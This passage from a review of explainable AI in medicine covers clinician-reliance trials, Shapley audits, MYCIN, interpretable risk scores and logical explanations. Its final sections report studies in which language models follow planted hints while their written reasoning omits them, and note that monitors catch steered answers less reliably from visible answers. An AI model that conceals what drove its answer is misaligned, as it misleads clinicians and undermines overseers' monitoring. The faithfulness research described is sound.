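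The results only partly support this. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. Its diagnosis was right in 80% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 75% with the bare format, while the first diagnosis on the list was right in 65%. One more correct diagnosis in 20 cases could raise a group's accuracy by up to five points even if the explanation had no effect.

Spitzer and colleagues accounted for differences in GPT-4's accuracy in two ways. When they included every case and adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4 was right, radiologists still did better with step-by-step reasoning than with the other formats. When they used only the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. Radiologists were right in 94.0% of these cases with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the bare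 diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues note that the second analysis leaves out cases where the help made a larger difference.

The rate at which radiologists followed wrong diagnoses tests more directly whether the reasoning exposed errors. With step-by-step reasoning, they followed 30.4% of wrong diagnoses. With the bare format, they followed 25.0% when the few words accompanying the diagnosis were correct and 30.6% when those words were incorrect. Step-by-step reasoning therefore made radiologists no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses than almost no explanation did. It looked good mainly in comparison with the list, where radiologists followed a wrong first diagnosis 63.3% to 80.0% of the time.

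The radiologists also don't seem to have relied much on the reasoning to check a diagnosis. When GPT-4 was right but its reasoning was incorrect, they agreed with the diagnosis 94.0% of the time, compared with 90.8% when the reasoning was correct. Some had probably recognised the condition themselves and didn't need the reasoning, so high agreement with correct diagnoses is weak evidence that the explanations helped.

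### Citations that clinicians can check

A rationale can include supporting evidence, which a SHAP chart lacks, and a source is easier to check than a chain of reasoning. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. To test it, 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with its sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

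The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Chanda and colleagues measured appropriate reliance with two rates, each of which would be 100% if reliance were perfect. When physicians were wrong at first and CORA was right, they switched to its answer 64.3% of the time. When physicians were right at first and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer 64.6% of the time.

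These figures varied greatly with whether the physicians thought the citations supported CORA's answer. When they judged that at least one source did, they adopted 76.9% of CORA's correct answers, compared with 34.0% when they thought none did. But when CORA was wrong and they had been right, they kept their own answer in only 34.8% of decisions (8 of 23) if they saw support, compared with 92.0% (23 of 25) if they saw none.

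The citations may not have caused this difference, because Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random. A physician who was already starting to agree with CORA's answer may have judged its sources more generously. The study also had no group that saw the answers without sources, so the answers alone could have produced the overall gain in accuracy.

Relying on citations was still sensible on average. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians saw at least one supporting source, compared with 65.8% of the others. But sources sometimes seemed to support a wrong answer, and in those cases even trained physicians often gave up a correct one.

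### Do Shapley explanations help people decide?

Most of these trials tested heat maps, similar images or text. The transfusion study used SHAP but did not report accuracy. Two studies from 2026 come closer to testing whether Shapley values improve decisions.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes and lists the ten most important items behind each dose. It uses an extension of Shapley values that also assigns contributions to pairs of features. With the system's help, junior clinicians chose doses significantly more accurately, while senior clinicians' accuracy changed little. Both groups became more confident. This result supports the use of explanations only if clinicians would have done worse with the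 recommended dose alone.

He and colleagues also adjusted the explanations to fit medical knowledge. A panel of three experts reviewed them repeatedly, and engineers turned the experts' objections into constraints on the calculation. This made the explanations more plausible but may have made them less faithful to the model. If the dosing model had learned something medically absurd, an explanation constrained to make medical sense could hide it.

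The most thorough test of Shapley explanations is an audit by Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (April 2026). They collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, who decided whether each case was a risk. The cases came from five datasets, on maternal health, credit, home loans, income and payment fraud. Participants saw the model's score either alone or with a bar chart of the four largest feature contributions and short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". The charts came from eight versions of Shapley values, which differed in how they filled in missing features.

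None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy. The estimates were imprecise, so a moderate benefit or harm remains possible. Several versions made participants more confident. Conditional filling, which uses reference cases that match the known features, raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58% compared with no explanation. Comparing the case with altered inputs that change the prediction raised the odds by 55%.

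The two versions that raised participants' confidence the most were also among the least precisely calculated. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate the contributions so that they could produce charts within milliseconds. The approximation agreed with the slower reference calculation on the most important feature only 63% of the time for conditional filling and 53% of the time for the version with altered inputs.

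The audit also examined the standard tests for rating explanations without asking people. One test removes features in order of importance and measures how quickly the model's confidence falls. Another adds them back and measures how quickly its confidence rises. Others measure whether an explanation concentrates on a few features, or how much it changes when the case changes slightly.

Explanations that scored high on these tests were not clearer to people. The version that scored best when features were removed had the lowest clarity ratings of the eight, and the version that scored best when features were added back had the second lowest. People tended to be less confident when explanations concentrated on fewer features, although researchers often assume that shorter explanations are easier to use. The tests may still measure faithfulness, but a developer can't use them to choose the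 explanation that people will find most useful.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared the test scores with ratings of clarity and confidence, not with improvements in accuracy. No version improved accuracy, so there was little real benefit for the test scores to predict. Only the maternal health data were clinical, and only five participants were professional fraud analysts, so the results may not apply to doctors. Still, the lack of improvement in accuracy is the best available evidence on Shapley charts, and it is consistent with the ultrasound study, where explanations led to little or no gain.

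### Why persuasion can look like better judgement

In several of these trials, the AI alone did better than the people who used it. The ultrasound model was off by 9.4 days on average, compared with 14.3 days for clinicians who saw its estimates and explanations. GPT-4 outperformed every group of radiologists. People judging moles reached 75.8% accuracy with the AI's help, but would have reached 83.3% by copying its answer every time.

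When the AI is more accurate than its users, anything that makes them follow it more often will tend to raise their average accuracy, whether it is a good explanation or just a confident tone. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't show that people understood the model or learned when to doubt it.

In the mole results, the benefit of written explanations depends on the AI's accuracy. With an AI that was right in 10 of 12 cases, written explanations raised people's accuracy by about three points more than bare predictions did. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right only half the time, bare predictions would lower their accuracy by (14.6 − 8.6) ÷ 2 = 3.0 points, and written explanations by (21.1 − 13.4) ÷ 2, or about 3.9 points. Written explanations would lose their advantage if the AI was right in fewer than about 58% of cases.

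An explanation improves judgement if it makes people follow right advice more often and wrong advice less often than they would with the prediction alone. None of these trials clearly shows this effect in clinicians. In the ultrasound study, appropriate reliance rose by only 3.4 points, which could easily be chance. Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning were no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses than those given only a diagnosis. The physicians who looked at skin photographs mostly resisted wrong advice, but they also did so when shown only the prediction.

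A hospital testing whether its explanations help should therefore include wrong predictions and report the results for them separately. The pneumonia network, for example, did well on images from its own hospitals and badly on those from Indiana. If its explanations had been equally convincing in both places, doctors in Indiana would have been more likely to follow predictions that were much less reliable.

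## Which models and methods expose the decision rule itself?

If a model is simple enough, or records the rules it applies, a doctor can read how it reached a decision. If it is too complex to read, logical methods can sometimes prove which of the patient's features were enough to determine the output. Both approaches reveal more of the decision procedure than a list of feature contributions does, but neither provides the medical reasons behind it.

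### What MYCIN could explain

MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on antibiotics, applied its rules to a doctor's answers to its questions. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which the doctor types WHY when asked whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. MYCIN prints that the answer will help to determine the organism's category, followed by what it has already established about the organism's stain, shape and use of oxygen, and the rule it is trying to apply. Under this rule, if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a weight of 0.8, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria.

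Typing WHY again shows the next goal up, which is to identify the organism. Typing HOW moves down the chain of reasoning and shows how MYCIN reached a conclusion. If the doctor asks how MYCIN established the organism's use of oxygen, it names the rule it used. If the doctor asks about the stain, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor answered. These answers are faithful because MYCIN takes them from a record of the goals it pursued and the rules that succeeded or failed.

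*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) describes an attempt to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. The attempt worked less well than expected because the rules left out the knowledge that justified them. For example, one rule prohibits prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth, but the program did not contain this information, so it could display the rule but not explain the reason for it.

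According to another rule, if a patient with bacterial meningitis takes steroids, the cause may be *E. coli* or one of two other bacteria. A specialist recognizes the medical reason for this rule, which is that steroids weaken the immune system and let bacteria that normally live in the body cause an infection. A student who doesn't know this sees only an association between steroids and *E. coli*.

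The explanations also left out part of the procedure. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroid rule was number 543. A student could easily mistake this for a diagnostic strategy. The weights are also hard to interpret because, as Clancey notes, they mix the strength of the evidence with how important it is to consider a diagnosis when choosing treatment.

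The doctors who followed such rules often couldn't justify them either, or could do so only slowly and tentatively. Clancey thinks experts rarely need the intermediate steps, because these stay the same from one patient to the next. A justification can be useful even if it is false. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis by imagining that the bacteria eat the glucose. Research has discredited this account, but it still helps people remember the rule.

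To supply the missing reasons, Clancey wrote a program that linked the findings in 40 meningitis rules to the steps of an infection. One of its explanations was that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs. This knowledge had to come from outside the rules. Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) called such justifications post-hoc design rationales, which help people understand why someone wrote a rule but don't prove it correct.

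### A risk score the doctor can add up

Modern interpretable models learn their rules from data instead of taking them from experts. 2HELPS2B, for example, estimates a hospital patient's risk of having a seizure during monitoring with an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. The RiskSLIM algorithm produced it by searching for a few findings and small whole-number points that together predict seizures well.

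| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief rhythmic bursts that may be seizure activity | 2 |
| Repeating discharges or slow waves on one side of the brain, or repeating discharges on both sides independently | 1 |
| Extra rhythmic, fast or sharp activity on top of those patterns | 1 |
| A repeating pattern faster than twice a second (with one exception) | 1 |
| Isolated discharges typical of epilepsy | 1 |
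| An earlier seizure, or a recent suspected one | 1 |

The total gives the risk. *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score* (Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues, 2020) compared the predictions with what happened to 2,111 new patients at six centres.

| Total points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
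| Patients who had a seizure | 4% | 15% | 34% | 55% | 75% | 93% |

Suppose a patient has had a seizure before, and the EEG shows repeating discharges on one side and isolated discharges elsewhere. Each of these adds one point, so the score is 3 and the predicted risk is 50%. The doctor can compare each finding with the recording and redo the sum. If the isolated discharges turn out to be an artefact, the risk falls to 27%. If instead a pattern faster than twice a second appears, the risk rises to 73%. The doctor can also see what the score leaves out, such as whether the patient is in a coma, and take that into account separately.

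A model with fewer inputs also leaves fewer chances for typing errors. Rudin points out that the COMPAS reoffending score needs more than 130 inputs. If people mistyped 1% of them, more than half of the forms would contain an error. With six inputs, the share would be about 6%.

A SHAP chart of the same patient looks much less informative. Suppose the reference patient has none of this patient's three findings and a risk of 5%. The findings are interchangeable in the score, so each gets (50 − 5) ÷ 3 = 15 percentage points. But removing one of them would lower the risk by 23 points. As with the fever and cough scores, a different rule could produce the same chart, such as one that keeps the risk at 5% unless all three findings are present.

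SHAP does better if it explains the total points instead of the risk. The total is a plain sum, so each finding gets exactly +1. But the brief rhythmic bursts get 0 because neither this patient nor the reference patient has them, so the doctor still wouldn't learn that they count double.

The score has its own limits as an explanation. A specialist has to read the EEG first, and the score doesn't include instructions for recognising the patterns. A neurologist may know why discharges on one side of the brain make a seizure more likely, but the score doesn't include the reason, just as MYCIN didn't include the effect on teeth.

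### Do readable models predict as well as black boxes?

On tables of data with meaningful features, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. At least for such data, Rudin rejects the common belief that a hospital must give up accuracy to get a model that doctors can read. Three if-then rules about age and past crimes were as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin also reports that she has never encountered a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box.

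Readability may even improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on the same data. Because the team could interpret the results, it found faulty data and false assumptions, and fixing these improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did.

In *Comparison of machine learning models for seizure prediction in hospitalized patients*, Struck, Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2019) compared a neural network, a regression model and RiskSLIM by training them on 4,629 recordings and testing them on another 3,087. RiskSLIM produced exactly the same points score as before, 2HELPS2B.

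| | Neural network | Regression | 2HELPS2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Patients rated low-risk (under 5%) | 38% | 31% | 43% |
| Low-risk patients who had no seizure | 97% | 97% | 97% |

The network's small but statistically significant lead in AUC means it ranks about two more pairs of patients in every hundred correctly. The hospitals wanted to find patients who don't need long monitoring, and the points score did at least as well at that. It cleared more patients, and the share of them who later had a seizure was no higher.

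However, the network received specialists' findings from the EEG rather than the recording itself. The specialists had already done much of the difficult work, and a network trained on the raw signal might find patterns that their categories miss. Rudin also helped to develop RiskSLIM, so the comparison is not independent evidence for her claim.

Rudin accepts that deep networks have brought major gains on images. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, Rudin and Carlson (2019) also call deep learning the leading technique for computer vision, although they think it has no lasting advantage on most other problems. They argue that designers can build some interpretability into a network without making it less accurate. The ultrasound model that Nicolson and colleagues tested is a network of this kind. A clinician can see which earlier images it matched but not why it treated them as similar,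 so it is much less interpretable than a sum of six findings.

### FlowXAI and the diagnosis of lymphoma

*Self-explaining artificial intelligence for the classification of B cell non-Hodgkin lymphoma* (Thrun, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea on data that are harder to put in a short table. It presents FlowXAI, a system for diagnosing lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, from flow cytometry data. Flow cytometry measures proteins on individual blood cells, here with 50,000 measured events in each of three tubes per patient.

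FlowXAI learns rules that select groups of cells by whether their levels of certain proteins are above or below a threshold. It applies separate sets of rules to each tube at each stage of the diagnosis, and a decision tree combines the results. The first stage separates healthy samples from lymphoma, and later stages narrow down the type. The user can see which groups of cells led to a diagnosis and trace the rules that selected them. FlowXAI also rates each diagnosis as confident, probable or challenging, depending on how closely the results from the sets of rules agree.

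Thrun and colleagues evaluated FlowXAI on 19,493 blood samples, repeatedly training on 80% and testing on the rest. It distinguished lymphoma from healthy blood with 94.2% accuracy. They measured performance on the detailed diagnosis with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0% for guessing and 100% for perfect classification and remains informative when some diseases are rare. FlowXAI scored 81.8%, compared with 83% for a deep network from an earlier study. The network's score comes from a single split of the data, so the small difference could easily be due to chance.

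Thrun and colleagues also report 85.1% for FlowXAI, which is higher than the network's score but excludes the samples that FlowXAI rated challenging, about 11% of the total. The network was scored on all of its test samples. Leaving out the hardest cases would raise almost any model's score. The ratings are still useful, since 94.3% of confident diagnoses were correct, compared with 79.5% of challenging ones.

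FlowXAI can also learn from few examples. Trained on 512 samples, about 1/36 as many as the network used, it scored 87% on the samples it rated confident, which were only 49% of the total. It scored 23% on the 21% it rated challenging.

The same study contains a simpler test of Rudin's claim. Thrun and colleagues trained a random forest and a linear model on each tube separately. The forest scored 79%, 72% and 71%, and the linear model scored 79%, 73% and 72%. The more complex model therefore did no better. However, a doctor couldn't easily read the linear model either, because its inputs were features that software had derived from the cell measurements.

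FlowXAI has not yet had a prospective trial. The second hospital where it was tested used different antibodies, so Thrun and colleagues had to retrain it there, and the result supports the method more than the finished model. The filter that removes unusual training samples also had access to the whole dataset before the team divided it, which affects the 512-sample result but not the 81.8% result. Thrun and colleagues recommend leaving the diagnosis of several types of lymphoma mainly to experts, because the measured proteins don't distinguish these types well. They measured diagnostic accuracy but did not test whether the displayed rules help haematologists notice a wrong diagnosis.

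### Which findings guarantee the output?

For a model that nobody can read, an abductive explanation offers a precise statement about one prediction. It is a set of the patient's feature values that guarantees the output whatever values the other features take, and from which no feature can be dropped without losing the guarantee. If $f$ is the model and $v$ the patient, a set of features $S$ guarantees the output when

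$$\text{for every possible } x:\quad x_S = v_S \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(v)$$

The seizure patient with three points provides a small example. Suppose the output is "high risk", which in 2HELPS2B means two points or more. To find an explanation, start with all six findings fixed and try to release them one at a time:

- Releasing the three absent findings is safe, because they could only add points.
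- Releasing the earlier seizure is also safe, because the two kinds of discharge still give two points.
- Releasing either kind of discharge is not safe, because the total could then fall to one.

Repeating discharges on one side and isolated discharges together guarantee "high risk". If the search had released the findings in a different order, it could have kept the earlier seizure and one kind of discharge instead, because any two of the three findings form an abductive explanation. The doctor can now see that one finding could be wrong without changing the category, which the three equal SHAP bars did not show.

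Its counterpart, a contrastive explanation, is a minimal set of features whose values would have to change to alter the output. Any two of the three findings also form a contrastive explanation here, because removing two leaves only one point.

The number of explanations can grow quickly. If a patient had 20 findings and any ten were enough to guarantee the model's prediction, there would be 184,756 abductive explanations. Each would be correct, but a doctor who saw only one of them could easily think that the other ten findings didn't matter.

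### Shapley values built on guarantees

nuSHAP, a tool that Létoffé and colleagues present as a replacement for SHAP, condenses all these explanations into one number per feature. It keeps Shapley's averaging over orders but changes what a group of features is worth. A group gets 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 if it doesn't. In the regression tree where SHAP gave the deciding feature zero, nuSHAP gives that feature 1 and the irrelevant one 0.

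For the seizure patient, the guarantee first holds when the second of the three findings is added. Each finding is second among the three in a third of the orders, so each gets ⅓. SHAP also gave them equal shares.

nuSHAP and SHAP differ for a patient whose three points come from brief rhythmic bursts (2) and an earlier seizure (1). The bursts alone guarantee "high risk", so nuSHAP gives them 1 and the earlier seizure 0. SHAP, applied to the percentage risk, gives the bursts 30 percentage points and the earlier seizure 15. nuSHAP's 0 is correct because the earlier seizure wasn't needed for the category. But that seizure raised the predicted risk from 27% to 50%, which the doctor would probably want to know.

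nuSHAP would answer differently if the output were the exact risk. Only all six findings together guarantee 50%, so each would get ⅙, including the four the patient doesn't have. Its numbers therefore depend heavily on which changes in the output count as a change.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the two tools' feature rankings on 11 datasets and concluded that there is "essentially no correlation" between them. Their own figures are more varied. They measured how far the top five features overlap, giving the highest ranks the most weight, on a scale where 0 means no overlap and about 0.97 is the most that five features can reach. When they ranked SHAP's contributions by size regardless of sign, the average overlap was:

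| Dataset | Model | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | decision tree | 0.84 |
| Artificial logic problem (mux6) | decision tree | 0.69 |
| DNA sequences | boosted trees | 0.43 |
| Spam emails | nearest neighbours | 0.42 |
| Income (adult) | logistic regression | 0.31 |
| Insurance customers (coil2000) | boosted trees | 0.08 |
| Handwritten digits | neural network | 0.00 |

The description fits the digits and the insurance data, but not the flowers. The flower dataset has only four features, so some overlap is inevitable, but two random rankings would average an overlap of about 0.41, half the observed value. For the spam data, with 57 features, random rankings would average about 0.03. Overlap also varied widely between individual cases, from 0.05 to 0.94 on the spam data, so a doctor couldn't assume that the two tools agree or disagree about a particular patient.

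### What the guarantees cost

Checking a guarantee means ruling out every possible counterexample. This can be fast for decision trees and some other models, but it is computationally hard for many others. nuSHAP avoids the problem for complex models by checking only a sample of cases. As a result, it took 49 seconds per image on the handwritten digits, compared with 281 for SHAP.

The sampled version, however, no longer provides a guarantee. It accepts a set of features if no case in the sample shares the patient's values for those features but has a different output. If nobody else in the sample has a lactate of exactly 4.37, lactate passes the test on its own because no case contradicts it. Grouping the values into ranges would reduce this problem but make the explanation less exact.

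A full guarantee has the opposite problem, because it also covers patients who cannot exist. In 2HELPS2B, the extra activity in the third row of the table counts only when it appears on top of the patterns in the second row, so the absence of those patterns rules it out. For a patient with no points, five absent findings are therefore enough to guarantee a total of zero. The formal definition does not include this connection, so it requires all six. Researchers can add such facts as background knowledge, but they have to know them or learn them from data.

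The guarantee also doesn't establish that a model's reasoning makes medical sense. Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, try to address this by checking whether a model relies on "critical" findings, which are enough for a clinician to make a diagnosis. They count a diagnosis as aligned with clinical reasoning if every abductive explanation for it contains the critical findings. They tested three kinds of simple model on public data from 569 breast tumours and 303 patients examined for heart disease, with every feature reduced to yes or no.

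All the models correctly classified every case with the critical findings. On the heart data, between 6% and 14% of these diagnoses failed the test, depending on the model. On the breast data, the best model passed in only about 14% of cases. The test is demanding because a model can have several good reasons for the same conclusion, just as any two of the seizure patient's findings are enough for "high risk". Sonna and Grastien therefore also suggest a weaker test, in which only one explanation has to contain the critical findings.

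The larger problem is that no clinician chose the critical findings. Sonna and Grastien searched the training data for combinations that occurred only in positive cases. For breast cancer, they found few indentations in the cell nuclei together with a low texture value, and described this as enough for a clinician to diagnose cancer. But smooth nuclei usually suggest a harmless tumour. The study counts 357 cases as positive, which is the number of *benign* tumours in this dataset, so the labels appear to be reversed. The heart disease labels may be reversed too, since the critical findings there include no major vessels showing up on a scan, which normally counts against the disease. The logical guarantees would hold either way, because they concern only the model's output, not whether "positive" means that the patient is ill.

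## Can a language model's written reasoning serve as the explanation?

A language model can write an explanation that looks much more like a medical rationale than a SHAP chart does. For the intensive care patient with failing kidneys, it might write: "Creatinine has risen by half since yesterday and urine output is falling, so the risk of kidney failure is high." What this sentence reveals about the decision depends on how it came about. On a screen, all of these look the same:

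- The language model made the prediction itself and wrote the sentence before its answer. Such models produce text piece by piece, and everything they have written becomes input for the next piece, so the reasoning can influence the answer. Researchers call it a chain of thought.
- The language model answered first and wrote the sentence afterwards. The sentence cannot have influenced the answer, though it may still describe correctly what did.
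- Another model made the prediction, and the language model wrote about that model's output, for example its SHAP contributions.

A language model's written reasoning can be part of its decision procedure only if the model wrote it before the answer. The reasons GPT-4 gave in Hou and Wang's survey were not part of the decision procedure, because another model had made the prediction.

### A paragraph written from five SHAP contributions

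*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) describes MedROAD V3, a prototype that estimates the risk that a patient in cardiac intensive care will deteriorate within 12 hours. Boulanger has evaluated it only on past records. Every five minutes, the system turns the patient's record into 86 features. A collection of decision trees and two neural networks each estimate the risk, and a formula combines the three estimates into one score. If the score crosses a threshold, the software calculates SHAP contributions and sends the five largest, along with the score and the threshold, to Claude, Anthropic's language model. Claude must reply in three sentences that give the score and its significance, the two most important "physiological drivers" and the best immediate action.

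Boulanger shows one exchange with made-up inputs. The score was 0.843, and the prompt listed these contributions:

| Feature | Word in the prompt | SHAP contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of change of systolic blood pressure | reduced | −0.412 |
| Lactate | elevated | +0.383 |
| Mean heart rate | elevated | +0.221 |
| BNP, a sign of strain on the heart | elevated | +0.164 |
| Number of observations | reduced | −0.071 |

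Claude named elevated lactate and heart rate as the leading contributors. It recommended an urgent bedside check for poor blood flow to the tissues, with a repeat lactate test.

A doctor would take this to mean that the patient's lactate is high, but Claude never received the lactate value. The software wrote "elevated" because the *contribution* was positive, and a normal lactate can have a positive contribution if the reference patients' values were lower or the alarm model has learned something odd. The paragraph therefore presented a fact about the alarm model as a finding about the patient. The recommendation came from Claude's general medical knowledge, since the version Boulanger tested left out the vital signs, test results and medication list that the full design includes.

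Claude's prompt also contained very little information about the alarm model. The SHAP values explained only the decision trees, although the two neural networks have about as much weight in the final score. The prompt didn't show how the features interacted, what the other 81 contributed, or whether a lower lactate would have prevented the alert. A more capable language model would write better sentences from the same prompt, but it could not recover this missing information.

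Boulanger also had Claude write 180 narratives from real records. In 42% of them, the feature with the largest contribution described how staff had documented or managed the patient, and in another 23% it marked a missing measurement. The most common top feature was the time since admission to intensive care. But the prompt presented all five features as physiological. One narrative cited a reduced lactate value and, in the same sentence, "a pattern of missing lactate measurements, which raises concerns".

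One automatic check compared the numbers in each narrative with those in the prompt, and another searched for forbidden content. Together they rejected seven narratives, all by mistake. Four of these contained the phrase "white blood cell count", and the second check flagged "white" as a description of the patient. The software also labelled every change in a blood value as "rising", even when the value was falling. The first check couldn't catch this error because it compared only numbers. Boulanger has since corrected the labels but has not repeated the evaluation.

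Correct labels would expose a problem with the alarm model itself. A version trained only on the 29 features about documentation and missing measurements reached an AUC of 0.767, compared with 0.815 for all 86 features. A faithful narrative would therefore often have to attribute a high score to how long the patient has been in the unit or to which tests the staff have or haven't ordered. That explanation would be accurate but medically poor, as with the sepsis alert that may respond to doctors' own suspicions. Boulanger found that removing the 29 features lowered the AUC by only 0.007, so removing them seems a better remedy than wording the narrative more carefully.

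### Planting a hint in the question

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer has a better claim to be part of the decision procedure, but the model may still leave out what actually decided the answer. Researchers test this by planting an influence themselves, so that they know what the reasoning ought to mention. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the usual steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
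2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C".
3. If the model switches to C, count the hint as having influenced it.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. If a hint changes a model's answer on 30 questions and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 12 of them, the rate is 40%.

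Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in their 2023 paper, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They biased the prompts, such as by suggesting an answer or by always putting the right answer in the same position in the example questions. The models' answers shifted, but their written explanations did not mention the bias. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested newer models trained to reason at length before answering. Young reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than the faithful, so the models weren't omitting the hints for lack of space.

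Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and were only weakly related to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young's hints were more explicit, which probably explains part of the difference, so each rate describes how a model responds to a particular set of hints.

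The measured rate also depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. One of Young's methods accepted any reasoning that contained certain words, such as "professor", and passed the remaining cases to a panel of language models. Another used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the answer depended on the hint. On the same responses to the professor hint, the first method gave a rate of 97.3% and the second 53.9%. A model can easily mention the professor's opinion and then argue for option C as if it had reached that answer independently. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) therefore counts a case only if the reasoning states an intention to follow the cue. For clinical questions, *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) separates reasoning that adopts the cue from reasoning that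 reaches an answer on clinical grounds and uses the cue only to check it.

Even a high rate would show only that a model's written reasoning usually mentions the influences that researchers planted. The reasoning could still omit habits from training that nobody thought to test, such as a tendency to diagnose one disease more readily in men.

### Hints in medical questions

A mistaken diagnosis in a hospital record closely resembles a planted hint. It can pass from one progress note to the next until it looks like established history, and a language model that reads the record may adopt it.

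In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Without hints, the models got 86% to 92% right. With a hint that named a wrong option, ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while the other two models' explanations almost never did. A reader of the explanation would find medical arguments for an answer that came from the hint. This is true even though the hint was as blunt as "The correct answer is option B", which a model might reasonably treat as an instruction and which could excuse following it.

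In a much larger medical test, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, added misleading sentences to 8,627 questions from an existing benchmark. Each sentence was either a fabricated clinical claim that supported a wrong option or a bare assertion that this option was correct. For 1,153 of the questions, they also checked whether the models mentioned the added sentence.

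| | R1-14B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong option after fabricated evidence | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Chose it after a bare assertion | 73% | 62% | 49% |
| Visible answer did not mention the evidence | 10% | 54% | 52% |
| Visible answer did not mention the assertion | 73% | 93% | 87% |

All three models followed the assertion more often than the evidence, but mentioned the assertion less often. The assertion's supposed source also mattered. An assertion attributed to an authority raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the wrong option by 71 percentage points, while one attributed to the patient raised it by 4.

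The two smaller models, whose full reasoning can be read, mentioned the added sentence in 81% to 98% of their reasoning texts. These figures are much higher than Young's, but they include cases in which the model noticed the sentence and rejected it. The gap between the reasoning and the visible answer is more important. Young found a similar gap. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the full reasoning of their leading models, so a doctor who uses one sees only the less informative text.

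Linzmayer and Elhadad had one language model look for other models' answers that were steered by something other than the clinical evidence. With false alarms set at 5% of normal cases, it caught 78% of the steered answers when it read gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, but at most 32% when it read any model's visible answer. The 78% is probably optimistic because they had given it tips based on the same data. Without the tips, it caught 46% from the reasoning and no more than 18% from the visible answers.

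### Does the answer depend on the written steps?

Reasoning may carry the influence of a misleading hint even if it never mentions the hint. To test this, Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 reasoning texts in which R1-14B had reached the wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They cut each text off at various points, placed the beginning under the same question with the hint removed, and had the model finish the text 30 times. Any remaining tendency towards the wrong answer must then come from the reasoning text.

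After fabricated evidence, the wrong answer reached a 50% probability about a third of the way through the typical reasoning text, compared with about 72% of the way through after a bare assertion. The reasoning thus steered the model towards its answer but left out the decisive first step, which was where the idea came from. The late shift after bare assertions is harder to interpret because there was no comparison with ordinary reasoning, and models may generally settle on an answer late.

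In other tests, the written steps seem to have had no effect on the answer. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed clinical details in exam questions. For example, they asked Llama-3.1-8B which drug prevents *chronic* mountain sickness instead of *acute* mountain sickness. The model still wrote about the acute form and gave the same answer. Across the models with readable reasoning, the text did not reflect the new detail and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of such cases.

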